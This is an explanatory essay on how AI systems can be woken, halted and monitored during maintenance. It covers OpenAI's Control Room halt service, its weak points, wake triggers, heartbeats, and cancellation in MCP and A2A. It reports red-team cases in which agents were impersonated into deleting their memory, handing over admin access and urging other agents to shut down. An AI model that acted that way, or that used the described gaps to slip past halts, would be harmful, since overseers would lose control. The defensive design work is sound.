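OpenAI has built a large halt mechanism at the inference service and has published details of how it works. OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced on 9 November 2026, introduces a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop their model output. The jobs include training runs, evaluations and data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence, which in outline is as follows:

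1. When a job starts, its code asks Control Room for an identifier. The request links the job to an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Each time the job needs model output, it sends the identifier with its request to an inference engine, which is the model running on its processors.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces the output only if the answer is yes.
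4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to mark its identifier as stopped. The engine then refuses the job's next request.

One job can use several models on different engines, and one engine can serve several jobs. Diario TI explains that a stopped identifier is invalid on all the engines, so the operator doesn't have to find each one involved, and other jobs on the same engines can continue. For reinforcement learning jobs with frontier models, the stop order can come from a monitor, a second model that reviews everything the first one does during training.

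This is also flag-checking, but a program outside the job does the checking. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI didn't leave the check to the job's own code because research teams write that code separately and change it often. The inference layer has only a few code paths, and OpenAI manages them centrally. A job with a bug, or one that has lost track of its own stop command, still can't get output without permission. The weak point would be an engine that skips the check, so OpenAI continuously searches for engines that someone has started without Control Room or with the check disabled, whether by accident or on purpose.

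The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI's definition of the 35 seconds as the maximum time between Control Room receiving the stop instruction and the job being unable to make further progress. The delay occurs because earlier permissions are cached so that Control Room doesn't have to answer a huge number of requests afresh. A job can continue until its cached permission expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

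A short calculation shows why the maximum matters more than the average here. Suppose each engine keeps its own permission for 35 seconds, and the engines renew theirs at unrelated times. A single engine would then stop after 17.5 seconds on average. But a job that uses $n$ engines stops completely only when the last permission runs out, which takes on average

$$35 \times \frac{n}{n+1} \text{ seconds}$$

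For ten engines this is about 32 seconds. OpenAI may have arranged its cache differently, but any large job that needs many separate permissions will tend toward the maximum.

If Control Room fails or someone disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. At the time of the announcement, this already applied to all research jobs with frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. As with a watchdog, permission lapses unless something renews it, so an attacker can't keep a job running by disabling the service that would stop it. However, a fault in that one service can halt every job. That may be tolerable for research, but a security agent that people depend on would also stop responding, so failing closed is a poor default for a system that has to be available for waking.

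Control Room stops less than its nickname of "kill switch" implies. ETV Bharat notes that the job's own code keeps running after the stop. A script that the job launched earlier could therefore still be deleting files. Control Room also doesn't cover the platform OpenAI uses to serve customers. Diario TI reports that OpenAI considers that platform already more centralised and says it can withdraw models from it quickly, but hasn't said how long this takes. The newspaper also points out that all the figures come from OpenAI and that no one has independently validated them.

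The effect of such a check on internal maintenance has to be inferred. It should stop compaction the next time the harness asks a model for a summary. In Behrouz and colleagues' procedure, it could stop the generation of new training texts, but fine-tuning on the existing texts might continue, because changing weights does not necessarily require output from an inference engine. The sleep that Lee and colleagues describe takes place while the model is working through a long text, possibly within a single request that the engine has already accepted. A check made only before each request would come too early to interrupt that sleep, so the engine would also need a way to abandon a request in progress.

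### Adding up the delay

The 35 seconds are only part of the time between the start of a problem and its end. The whole delay is

$$D = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{deliver}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time until someone or something notices the problem and decides to intervene. The interrupt then takes $t_{\text{deliver}}$ to reach the mechanism that will enforce it, and waits $t_{\text{check}}$ for that mechanism's next check. $t_{\text{safe}}$ is the time the system needs to reach a safe state, in which neither it nor anything it was changing causes further harm. Interrupt latency starts when someone sends the interrupt, so it covers only the last three terms.

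According to Diario TI, in a training run at OpenAI in September 2026, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They ended it by hand two and a half hours after the review began, so the whole process took about 168 minutes, nearly all of it after the alert.

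Now suppose the monitor had sent a stop order to a system like Control Room as soon as it raised the alert. Assume one second for delivery, the full 35 seconds for the check and, as a guess, two minutes for staff to end any scripts still running:

$$D = 15\text{ min} + 1\text{ s} + 35\text{ s} + 2\text{ min} = 17\text{ min } 36\text{ s}$$

Removing the 35-second delay would shorten the total by about 3%, while halving the detection time would shorten it by 43%. If the order had come only after people used the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for showing an alert to be false, the total would have been about 48 minutes. Faster detection requires computing, however, and OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model output it monitors.

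For a two-hour maintenance job that accepts no interrupts, the largest term may be $t_{\text{check}}$, in which case a better alarm would save almost no time. Letting the job check a flag every 20 seconds would cut the wait to at most 20 seconds. That wouldn't have been enough in the OpenClaw deadlock, because the reset command would have stayed in the queue and nothing would have set the flag.

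## Which events should wake the system, and who decides?

A system can be interrupted only if a person or device sends it a signal, so designers have to decide beforehand which events justify a wake, which justify a halt, and whose commands count. Allowing too few triggers makes an emergency wait until maintenance ends, while allowing too many may keep the system from ever finishing and may let strangers switch it on and off.

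### Dream Mode

*Simulating Human Cognition* (Su, 2026) proposes a design for this situation. Hong Su, a researcher at Chengdu University of Information Technology, wanted agents that can start thinking without a request from a user. The system has a clock that produces a regular scheduler tick. (Su calls it a heartbeat, a word that engineers more often use for a signal that a process is alive.) At each tick, a program called the scheduler selects an activity:

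$$a_k = \pi\left(\left[s_k^{\text{int}}, s_k^{\text{env}}\right]; \Theta\right)$$

Here $s_k^{\text{int}}$ is the system's internal state at tick $k$, including pending tasks and available memory, and $s_k^{\text{env}}$ is the state of the outside world. The policy $\pi$ maps both states to an activity $a_k$, such as executing a task, recalling a past event or dreaming. $\Theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.

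When no outside task needs immediate attention, the scheduler can put the system into Dream Mode. The system then disconnects from external inputs and does three kinds of internal work. It consolidates memory by summarising recent logs, indexing them by meaning instead of date, and archiving what is redundant. It runs simulations, such as replaying a past event with a different choice, and keeps their logs as training data. It also looks for gaps in its abilities and sets goals for closing them.

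If a "high-priority external event" occurs, the system "instantly wakes up", suspends its internal work and handles the event. It may then return to Dream Mode, record what happened and resume consolidation.

Su doesn't explain how a disconnected system would notice the event, or identify the part that must stay connected to do so. "Instantly" is also hard to reconcile with the tick. If the scheduler reads outside events only when the clock ticks, the delay would average 15 minutes for a half-hour tick, as with a stop flag. Su says only that the interval between ticks can be fixed or adaptive.

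Su also does not define "high priority". User commands, new sensor readings and changes in the environment are among the inputs the scheduler considers, and Su gives none of them precedence. Whether an owner's "stop" matters more than a drop in temperature depends on what the scheduler has learned.

Su wants a learned scheduler because fixed rules can't cover situations that nobody foresaw. But the only part of the system Su describes as immutable is a small loop that selects prompts, exchanges text with the language model, and manages how code is replaced and verified. Su doesn't include the wake rule in that loop, so as the design stands, training could replace it. Even if training never did, an operator couldn't tell from the design which events would wake the system.

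The scheduler's use of random choice makes this worse. When no known activity looks likely to work, as in an unfamiliar emergency, the scheduler chooses at random with probability $\epsilon$. With four possible activities and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it would randomly choose something other than the task $0.1 \times 3/4 = 7.5\%$ of the time. Su gives no value for $\epsilon$ and may have intended the wake rule to bypass this step, but doesn't say so.

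The experiments don't test any of this. Both use synthetic timetables. In the first, Su generated 1,800 days, assigning each hour a weather condition and one of six activities, such as "execute a task" or "rest". A small neural network took three days as input and predicted the next. Across 270 test days, its predictions included all six activities and had an entropy of 2.31 bits, compared with 2.35 in the data. Entropy here measures how evenly the hours are spread over the activities, so a timetable with every activity at the wrong hour could score equally well. The network correctly identified 78.3% of the hours assigned to the two rarest activities. Su doesn't report its accuracy across all hours.

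For the second experiment, Su added a seventh activity, which could occur only around midday in hot, sunny weather, and retrained the network. On the example day shown, the activity belonged at hour 12, but the network predicted it at hour 16. Su calls this a minor misalignment, which is fair for a moment of reflection, but a four-hour delay in waking the system would be serious. Neither experiment put a system into Dream Mode or sent it an emergency.

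Su modelled Dream Mode on biological sleep, which doesn't shut out the world completely. Elmeligy and colleagues note that biologists identify sleep partly by reduced responsiveness to stimuli, and that sleep is reversible. Sleeping people react more readily to their own name than to other names, and a parent may wake at a baby's cry after sleeping through louder traffic, so the brain must still be sorting sounds to some extent. The sorting is unreliable, though, and many children sleep through an ordinary smoke alarm. The comparison may suggest keeping a small component running to monitor incoming signals, but it doesn't show whether such a component would work in an AI system.

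### Four possible triggers

In practice, a designer can choose among several kinds of trigger, which differ mainly in who is able to set them off.

| Trigger | Who can set it off | How it can fail | Wake or halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated human command | Anyone with the right credential or access to the machine | Someone steals or forges the identity, or nobody is available | Either |
| Sensor or monitor crossing a threshold | The device, and anyone who can change what it measures | Faulty readings or a badly chosen threshold | Wake for trouble outside; halt for a fault in the maintenance |
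| Message that a classifier judges urgent | Anyone who can get a message to the classifier | Missed emergencies, false alarms, messages written to fool it | Wake only |
| Timer | Whoever set it beforehand | It doesn't fire, or the emergency comes earlier | Wake at a planned time; halt at a time limit |

### Commands from people

A human command is the only one of these triggers that can cover an emergency nobody planned for, provided the system can tell who sent it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when a model has to work this out from a conversation. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed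 that the account's user ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent could not see the earlier conversation from there, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. It began preparing a shutdown when asked, deleted the files containing its memory and instructions, and handed over administrative access.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without a stable ID. Having the harness check the ID before the model sees the command would be safer still, because a sender couldn't persuade the model to skip the check, and the check would also work while the model was busy with maintenance.

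A voice is no safer than a display name as proof of identity. The survey *Security of Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that attackers can use AI-generated content to impersonate an owner, or craft audio that people hear as noise but an agent recognises as the owner's voice. The survey lists these as possible attacks and does not estimate how often they succeed, but they are a good reason not to make a spoken "stop" the only credential for a halt.

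On many factory machines, anyone within reach may press the emergency stop, because a needless stop usually does much less harm than an injury. This rule doesn't work well for a system on the internet, which anyone online could potentially reach. An intruder would want to halt a company's security agent just before attacking. A physical button in a locked server room is a reasonable compromise, because only people with access to the room can press it and they don't have to remember a password in an emergency.

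One authorised person is too few, because that person may be asleep. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 70% chance of being reachable within five minutes and a 1% chance per year of having their credentials stolen. If these chances are independent, with three people the probability of reaching at least one is $1 - 0.3^3 = 97.3\%$, and the yearly risk of at least one theft is about 3%. With ten people, someone is almost always reachable, but the risk of theft is nearly 10%. Adding people after the third or fourth improves availability only slightly, so the list should be short. Some people on it may need permission only to wake the system, not to halt it.

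Other AI agents should meet a high standard before they go on the list. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher added a "security test day" to it, and the agent then tried to get other agents to shut down. If those agents had accepted its commands as authorised halts, anyone who could edit the document could have stopped them all.

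Verifying who sent a command doesn't give it priority. OpenClaw's *System* explains that even an event sent to an agent with the mode "now" waits behind existing work. The command returns as soon as the gateway accepts the event, before the agent has acted. OpenClaw also doesn't keep these events across a restart, so an owner who sent an urgent event during a stuck compaction and then restarted the gateway to end the compaction would have to send the event again.

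### Sensors and monitors

A sensor can raise an alarm at 3 a.m. when no one is awake. It responds to a measurement, such as the temperature of a server room or the rate of failed logins, and the designer decides in advance what value triggers the alarm. The weakness is that people can set off a sensor without authorization. If a thousand failed logins wake the system, anyone who can produce that many can wake it.

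Random errors are easier to deal with. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and one reading in a thousand is wrongly above the threshold, causing about 86 false alarms a day. If the harness instead requires two high readings in a row, and the errors are independent, the expected number falls to $86{,}400 \times 0.001^2 \approx 0.09$ a day, or roughly one every 12 days. This rule delays real alarms by one second, and it doesn't filter out false alarms from a broken sensor that is stuck on a high value.

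A reading that hovers around the threshold can also wake the system again and again. The usual remedy is to use two thresholds. For example, the harness might wake the system when a disk is 90% full, then block further wakes from that sensor until usage drops below 80%.

An alarm about an intrusion in the company's network should wake the security agent, but if a consolidation job is writing to files it shouldn't touch, the alarm should halt the job.

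### Messages that a classifier judges urgent

Many emergencies first appear as ordinary text that no sensor measures, such as an email from a customer whose account has been hacked. A small classifier model can read incoming messages while the main system is occupied and sort them into urgent and not urgent.

The difficulty is that emergencies are rare. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive and two of them are real emergencies. The classifier catches 99% of emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On average, it flags $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$ real emergencies and $0.01 \times 9{,}998 \approx 100$ ordinary messages, so the probability that an alarm is real is

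$$\frac{1.98}{1.98 + 99.98} \approx 1.9\%$$

If each false wake takes five minutes, the system loses more than eight hours. If all the messages came during a two-hour maintenance job, an alarm would arrive about every 70 seconds, and the system would not have time to get back to the job between alarms.

Catching 100% of emergencies instead of 99% would barely change this. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier would have to flag only about one ordinary message in 5,000, a false-alarm rate fifty times lower. If a second classifier with the same error rates checked only the flagged messages and made its mistakes independently, about two real emergencies and one false alarm would remain. But two language models are likely to make mistakes on many of the same messages, so the improvement would probably be smaller. A person on duty could also do the second check, reading flagged emails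 without waking the system.

These figures hold only if nobody is trying to cause alarms. Anyone who learns which words the classifier treats as urgent can put them in every message. A classifier run on strangers' messages should therefore never be able to halt the system.

### Timers, and the case of Rosetta

A persuasive email can't influence a timer, but a timer also can't respond to anything that happens before it goes off. Timers can also fail. By default, a scheduler prompts OpenClaw agents every 30 minutes to check for anything that needs attention, but Shapira and colleagues found that scheduled tasks often didn't run. Someone then had to notice and tell the agent to check its email. An OpenClaw update during the study fixed part of the problem.

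The European Space Agency once relied on a timer to wake its Rosetta probe, which was on its way to a comet. The probe ran on solar power and had to travel so far from the Sun that it couldn't keep all its systems on. On 8 June 2011, controllers sent a last command that shut down almost everything, including radio contact with Earth, according to AFP's *Comet chasing probe goes into hibernation in 10 year trek* (2011). Only the computer and several heaters stayed on, and Solar Daily's *Rosetta to sleep through loneliest leg of comet mission* mentions a single computer timer counting down 136 weeks. If engineers had discovered a dangerous software fault in 2012, they couldn't have woken the probe to correct it.

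Rosetta's alarm was set for 10:00 GMT on 20 January 2014. ESA's *The most important alarm clock in the Solar System* explains that the star trackers, which work out the probe's orientation, first needed around six hours to warm up. Rosetta then had to stop spinning and point its antenna at Earth, and its signal took another 45 minutes to reach us. ESA (2014) reported that the signal arrived at 18:18 GMT, more than eight hours after the alarm. A system can take hours to wake after the trigger, which is another reason to be careful with words like "instantly".

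Rosetta's signal arrived within the expected hour but later than controllers had hoped. Behind the Black's *Rosetta's revival from hibernation came 18 minutes late*, a blog post quoting a news report, attributes 15 minutes of the delay to the computer checking its clock only every quarter of an hour. The other 18 minutes came from the computer rebooting at the start of the wake sequence, as ESA's operations blog confirms. Clark (2014), in *ESA says Rosetta in good shape after 31-month snooze*, quotes the spacecraft operations manager, Andrea Accomazzo, on the software problems during hibernation: "We had never seen them before."

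Rosetta completed its wake sequence despite the reboot, and an AI system's alarm should also survive a restart. But ESA turned off the probe's radio because it lacked power. A data centre running a consolidation job is rarely so short of power, so its operator can keep other ways to reach the system and use a timer as a backstop. A timer that enforces a limit on the job should run separately from it, as a watchdog does.

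### Keeping false wakes under control

An attacker who can't halt the system may still be able to keep it from finishing anything by waking it constantly. The harness has to filter these interruptions because the model can't easily resist them itself. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but still answered whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to mute incoming messages.

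One filter is a secret token that a program must present to wake the agent. The copy of OpenClaw's documentation in openskynet, a Hugging Face repository, describes a filter that rejects callers without the token and temporarily blocks those who fail repeatedly. The block makes the token harder to guess but doesn't limit how often a caller with the right token can wake the agent. The documentation gives the example of a wake with the text "New email received". If a mail service holds the token and sends a wake for each new email, anyone who knows the address can wake the agent by sending an email.

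The harness therefore also needs to limit the number of wakes. A limit per sender isn't enough, because one attacker can pose as many senders. The threat model for autonomous agents in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes an attacker who creates a swarm of agents, each with a valid identity, and exhausts the service's resources. With a limit of one wake per sender per hour, a thousand such identities could still cause a thousand wakes an hour. A limit on total wakes would stop this, but the attacker could then use them all and leave none for a real emergency. Authorised people and trusted sensors therefore need a separate allowance that other senders can't use.

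Even without an attacker, a limit on wakes can block real emergencies. Suppose the harness allows the classifier four wakes per job, and the job produces the 102 alarms from the example above in random order. Each real emergency among them has only about a 4% chance of being in the first four. The remaining alarms should go to a person or a second check, because discarding them would make the classifier nearly useless.

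Halts don't need a limit of this kind. A second halt does nothing to a system that has already stopped, so the harness can obey every halt from a verified sender. It also shouldn't use a classifier to judge whether an authorised person meant the halt. A button or a fixed command needs no interpretation, and even a classifier with 99% accuracy would block one genuine halt in a hundred.

A classifier can work alongside the fixed stop command without being able to block it. OpenClaw's fixed list of stop phrases missed all of Summer Yue's messages, but a classifier would probably have understood "STOP OPENCLAW". If the classifier wrongly read 1% of ordinary messages as stops, an owner who sent 50 a day would trigger a needless stop about every two days. That would be tolerable if the system paused and asked the owner to confirm.

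A learned scheduler like Su's could have a similar role. The operator would write a short list of events that always wake the system and keep it where training can't change it. The scheduler could learn to wake the system for other events, within the limit on wakes.

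## How can people outside tell whether the system is working, stuck or failed?

People need some idea of what a system is doing before they interrupt it, but during maintenance it may send them nothing. A consolidation job that is going well looks the same as one that has hung or crashed to someone waiting for a reply. But a job that is going well should usually be left alone, while a hung job needs to be halted and a crashed one needs to be restarted.

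Waiting longer helps only when people know how long the job normally takes. Dust's compactions usually finish within a minute, so five minutes of silence suggest a fault, but an hour of silence could be normal for a job that rewrites memory or weights.

### Four signals

The question "is it running?" combines four questions that can have different answers:

- Is the system alive, meaning that its process exists and is still executing code?
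- Is it making progress, meaning that it keeps completing parts of the job?
- Is it able to take work, so that a new request would get a response in the usual time?
- Is it able to accept an interrupt, so that a wake or halt sent now would take effect within a known limit?

During the OpenClaw compaction deadlock, the gateway was alive but kept attempting compaction without making progress. New messages and the reset command couldn't get through, but operators could still stop the gateway by killing it from the host machine.

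| Situation | Alive | Making progress | Able to take work | Able to accept a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy consolidation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenClaw deadlock | Yes | No | No | Only at the host machine |
| Idle agent with a broken override | Yes | Nothing to do | Yes | No |
| Crashed process | No | No | No | Nothing left to halt, except programs it started |

A broken override is easy to overlook in an idle agent because the agent answers every message promptly.

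Web service operators already separate some of these signals. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running server software, restarts a program that fails its "liveness" check, but only stops sending requests to one that fails its "readiness" check. A consolidating agent should pass the first check and fail the second. If the liveness check required the model to answer a question, Kubernetes would keep restarting an agent that was consolidating normally.

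The harness has to measure progress by counting completed steps. Counting attempts would have made the OpenClaw deadlock look like progress, because compaction kept starting. The fourth signal requires sending a harmless test message along the same route as a real interrupt. A reply shows that the route works as far as the program that answered, but that program might still fail to end the job.

### A minimal status message

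Six fields are enough to help an operator choose between waiting, waking and halting. The example below shows them for an invented consolidation job that starts at 3 a.m.

| Field | Example | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Current phase | Scoring candidate memories | The job |
| Start time | 03:00:00 | The harness that launched the job |
| Latest permitted end | 05:00:00 | The operator, with a timer outside the job to enforce it |
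| Last progress | 212 of 600 notes, at 03:41:20 | An outside observer that counts finished notes and records the time |
| Would a halt now be clean? | No, but within 20 seconds | The job |
| Who can be reached | The engineer on call, who answered a test message at 02:55 | The staff's paging system |

The system may report its own phase and whether a halt would be clean, because this information is often available only from inside the job. An outside observer should measure anything that would reveal a fault, because a job that hangs can't report that it has hung. Its last message would keep showing "scoring candidate memories" indefinitely. If the observer records when the progress count last changed, people can see that nothing has happened for half an hour.

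The phase is most useful when it also shows what the job could damage. OpenClaw divides its nightly memory job into three phases, light, REM and deep, and only the deep phase writes to the long-term notes in MEMORY.md. An owner who sees "REM" therefore knows that a halt can't leave that file half rewritten. OpenClaw's Dreams tab shows the status of each phase and the time of the next run, but its documentation doesn't say that the tab shows when the job should end at the latest or when it last made progress. Without those times, an owner could see which phase the job was in but not whether it was stuck there.

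OpenClaw makes some failures visible. If the model fails to write the night's diary entry, the program writes a placeholder and reports a "degraded outcome". A night with nothing to process is harder to recognise, because OpenClaw records its completion internally but creates no memory files. An owner who only looks for new files couldn't tell that night from one when the job never ran.

The job must not be able to change its own deadline. If it could, a stuck job could keep extending the deadline by ten minutes and never be late. A person or an outside program can grant an extension, and the new deadline then appears in the message.

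The field that shows whether a job can be halted cleanly should inform the operator without blocking the halt. A faulty job might report "not clean" forever, and even an accurate report can be out of date seconds later. An operator who halts the job despite a "not clean" report at least knows to expect some repair work.

### Heartbeats and false alarms

A heartbeat is a cheap way to show that a process is alive. Suppose the harness sends one every 10 seconds to a monitor on another machine. The network loses 1% of them, each independently of the others, and the monitor raises an alarm after three consecutive losses. The chance that three particular heartbeats all go missing is one in a million. With 8,640 heartbeats a day, the expected number of false alarms is

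$$8{,}640 \times 0.01^3 \approx 0.0086 \text{ per day}$$

or one in a little over 115 days.

If the process dies, the monitor raises an alarm 30 to 40 seconds later, assuming a heartbeat counts as lost once it is ten seconds late. Suppose the last heartbeat arrives at second 0. The next three are due at seconds 10, 20 and 30, and the alarm goes off when the third counts as lost, at second 40. The process died at some point in the first ten seconds, so 30 to 40 seconds passed before the alarm.

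Waiting for only two losses would sound the alarm ten seconds sooner but cause a false alarm about every 28 hours. Waiting for four would add ten seconds and reduce false alarms to about one every 32 years per system. The four-loss rule is excessive for a single system but reasonable for a company with a thousand of them, which would get one false alarm every 12 days instead of the nearly nine a day it would get with the three-loss rule.

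In practice, losses often come in bursts, because a router that is restarting loses everything sent through it. Suppose the network still loses 1% of heartbeats overall, but each loss gives the next heartbeat a 50% chance of going missing too. Bursts then begin at 0.5% of heartbeats, and a quarter of them last for at least three. The expected number of false alarms becomes

$$8{,}640 \times 0.005 \times 0.5^2 \approx 10.8 \text{ per day}$$

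This is more than a thousand times as many false alarms as before, even though the overall loss rate is the same. Waiting for a fourth loss would only halve the number. To get back below one false alarm in 115 days, the monitor would have to wait for 14 losses, which takes almost two and a half minutes.

Sending the heartbeats over a second route as well works better. If the two routes fail independently and the monitor raises an alarm only when both have lost three heartbeats in a row, false alarms fall to about one in 25 days with no added delay. The routes must not share a router, because an outage there would block both.

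An alarm during a network outage may also be partly justified, even if the system was running and working well. If the override uses the same route as the heartbeats, nobody could have halted the system during the outage, so it had lost the fourth signal.

The monitor should therefore respond to missing heartbeats by trying another route or calling a person. In the example with bursts, restarting the system automatically, as a watchdog might, could destroy healthy maintenance eleven times a day.

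Heartbeats from a background routine don't show whether the system is making progress, so the harness should attach the count of completed steps to each one. If a training batch usually takes 20 seconds and the slowest on record took 90, a count that hasn't changed for three minutes is a good reason to investigate.

### The New Horizons beacon

New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto in 2015, sends a much slower heartbeat. Much of the spacecraft has no power during hibernation, but NASA says the flight computer keeps monitoring the spacecraft's health and broadcasts a status tone to Earth every week. According to Spaceflight Now, a "green" tone means all is well, and a "red" tone means the computer has found a problem and needs help from the operations team. Lakdawalla (2007) wrote that ground stations would check the tone twice a week during the first hibernation, a two-week period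 in 2007.

The probe's longest hibernation so far lasted 321 days. Stored commands woke it, and controllers confirmed on 23 June 2026 that it was awake. Mission operations manager Alice Bowman said that every weekly report had been green (NASA, 2026). Each of the about 46 reports was one of two tones, so together they carried less information than six letters of ordinary text.

Signalling this rarely uses few resources, but it can delay news of a fault. The probe's signal now takes about 8 hours and 52 minutes to reach Earth. If a fault occurred just after one tone, mission control would learn of it from the next one, more than seven days later, and a command sent immediately would take almost nine more hours to reach the probe. That delay is acceptable for a spacecraft coasting through empty space, but it would be too long for an agent that guards a company's network. Waiting for three consecutive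 losses would take three weeks, so a single missing tone deserves a closer look.

A green tone also depends on the computer's own check of its health. The ground station can detect only whether a tone arrives and which tone it is. Operators send no commands during hibernation, so if the computer missed a fault in the probe's receiver, they might not discover it until they tried to use the receiver. The beacon therefore covers the first of the four signals well but leaves the fourth largely untested.

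Even so, it is a big improvement on Rosetta's 31 months of radio silence. The useful idea for AI systems is to have a small component send the status signal while the rest is unavailable. The harness can do this while a model is busy with maintenance.

### Status messages between agents

Developers can take some of these messages from two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to outside tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents hand each other tasks. In both, a client requests work and a server carries it out.

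MCP's latest revision, from July 2026, removes "ping", a message for checking whether the other side was responding, so this now has to be checked another way (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). According to the revision's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), any request can now go to any running copy of a server, so a reply from one copy would show little about the copy doing a particular job.

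Model Context Protocol's *Progress* (2026) allows a server to report progress by sending a number that must increase each time, with an optional total and a short text. The server may also send nothing. The number doesn't have to reach the total, so a server could report 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on forever without breaking the rule. To guard against this, Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) allows a client to restart its timeout after each progress message, but the client should always enforce a maximum timeout as well.

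Operations that take minutes or hours can use the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension. The server returns an identifier for the task, and the client then asks for the status at intervals. The status is "working", "input_required", "completed", "failed" or "cancelled". The extension's specification adds the times of creation and last update, an optional text message and a lifetime. The lifetime resembles a latest permitted end time, but the server sets it and may change it, so it can't replace a limit enforced from outside.

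In version 1.0 of A2A, each task is in one of nine states, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets a client request the current state or subscribe to a stream of updates. The stream must begin with the current state, so the client can't miss a change that happens just before it subscribes. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* shows that a status can also include the time the server recorded it.

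| | Ordinary MCP request | MCP task | A2A task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | None before the result | Five states | Nine states |
| Progress | Optional increasing number | Optional text | Updates and partial results, if the agent supports streaming |
| Reply to a cancellation | None | Empty acknowledgement | The task with its updated state |
| Does the server have to stop? | It should, with exceptions | No | It tries, without a guarantee |

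Neither protocol has a state for internal maintenance. An agent that compacts its context during a task would normally remain "working" throughout, and could stay "working" if the compaction hung. This fits A2A's aim of letting agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state or memory, but it means the agent's operator needs a separate status message for maintenance. Anthropic's Dreams interface, for example, has its own status values for memory jobs.

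### Why an acknowledged cancellation isn't proof

Suppose a client cancels a Model Context Protocol (MCP) task at 3:00:00 and receives the acknowledgement a second later. The server has confirmed that it received the request, but under the MCP extension it decides whether and when to stop. The task may still show "working" and may finish as "completed". The client is allowed to delete its own records of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, but it could then lose track of a job that was still rewriting the agent's memory at 3:05.

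Ordinary MCP requests provide even less confirmation. A server that receives a cancellation should stop working on the request and send no response, but it may ignore the cancellation if the request can't be cancelled. At first, the client can't tell whether the server has stopped, ignored the message or never received it, because it hears nothing in all three cases.

A failing Wi-Fi connection could also cancel maintenance that nobody wanted to stop. When an ordinary request travels over HTTP, the usual protocol of the web, the Model Context Protocol requires the server to treat a client's disconnection as a cancellation. Tasks avoid this problem because the client can reconnect and check the status with the same identifier.

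A2A returns the task's updated state, which is more informative than an empty acknowledgement. But "canceled" only describes the task in the server's records, so a script that the agent started earlier may still be deleting files.

An outside observer can confirm that the system has stopped by checking that the operating system no longer lists the process, that the model is producing no more output for the job and that the files have stopped changing. The screen should show "cancellation requested" until these checks succeed, when the operator's software can change the label to "stopped". The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications indicate when cancellation has been requested.

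### Does the status help an attacker?

A detailed status message would also help intruders. If a company published that its security agent would be consolidating until 5 a.m. and that no engineer was answering, they would know when to attack. The field about a clean halt could be just as dangerous, because it shows when a sudden stop would do the most damage.

Keeping the status secret gives only limited protection. OpenClaw's public documentation lists 3 a.m. as the default time for its memory job. An attacker could also send the agent a harmless request every few minutes and notice when the replies slow down. Running the job at a random time each night would make the published schedule less useful to an attacker but would do little to prevent detection through slow replies.

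The better approach is to show each group only the information it needs. Operators need all six fields. Customers need to know only that replies may be slow and whom to contact in an emergency. Strangers need nothing, and they shouldn't be able to learn the names of the staff on duty, who could be targeted with fake phone calls.

The A2A Protocol supports this kind of separation. A server may list only the tasks that the authenticated client is allowed to see. A request for any other task produces the same error whether the task is hidden or doesn't exist, so a stranger can't use the error to learn that a task exists. In OpenClaw, turning the memory job on or off requires owner or administrator rights, while the status command is read-only. For an agent with security duties, the operator should also restrict who can read the status.

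An intruder who has disabled the agent could also replay old heartbeats to make it look healthy. The harness can prevent this by including a number that increases with each message and signing the whole message with a secret key, so that the monitor rejects copies. This protection fails if the intruder also controls the harness, which is another reason to have a separate machine measure progress.

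An attacker who learns the schedule also gains much less from it if a second agent or a person is on duty during maintenance.

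## Can maintenance be stopped halfway without damage?

Maintenance can usually be stopped halfway without damage, provided the job doesn't change the version the system is using until the new version is complete. A halt then wastes the work done so far but does no other damage. A job that edits memory or weights in place is riskier, because a sudden stop can leave the system with a mixture of old and new.

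### What a sudden stop can leave behind

Suppose a job is merging two notes, "ask before deleting anything" and "the owner wants to approve deletions", into one. If it deletes both notes before writing the merged one, a halt between the two steps loses the rule. If it writes the merged note first, a halt between the steps leaves three redundant notes, which is untidy but harmless.

Compaction carries the same risk if the harness deletes old messages before it has saved the summary. A halt in between could leave a partial summary and no messages from which to finish it. Dust and OpenClaw avoid this by keeping the full history.

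Damage to weights can be harder to notice. A large model's weights usually fill several files. If a job is halted after replacing half of them, the model may still load without an error, because every file has the right size and format. But training adjusted the layers to work together, and a mixture of old and new layers may give worse answers for days before anyone works out why. A halt during the last step of Behrouz and colleagues' procedure could cause similar damage. If the update to the fast block had been saved to disk but the new parameters in the slower block had not, the restarted model would lack the knowledge that those parameters were meant to preserve.

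A halted job can also leave a lock behind. Some programs lock a file by creating a small marker next to it, and if the operating system kills the program, the marker stays and other programs keep waiting. A time limit on locks, like OpenClaw's five minutes, ends the wait, but a slow program may still be writing when its lock expires and another program takes over. The storage system can prevent conflicting writes by giving each new lock a higher number and rejecting writes that carry an older number.

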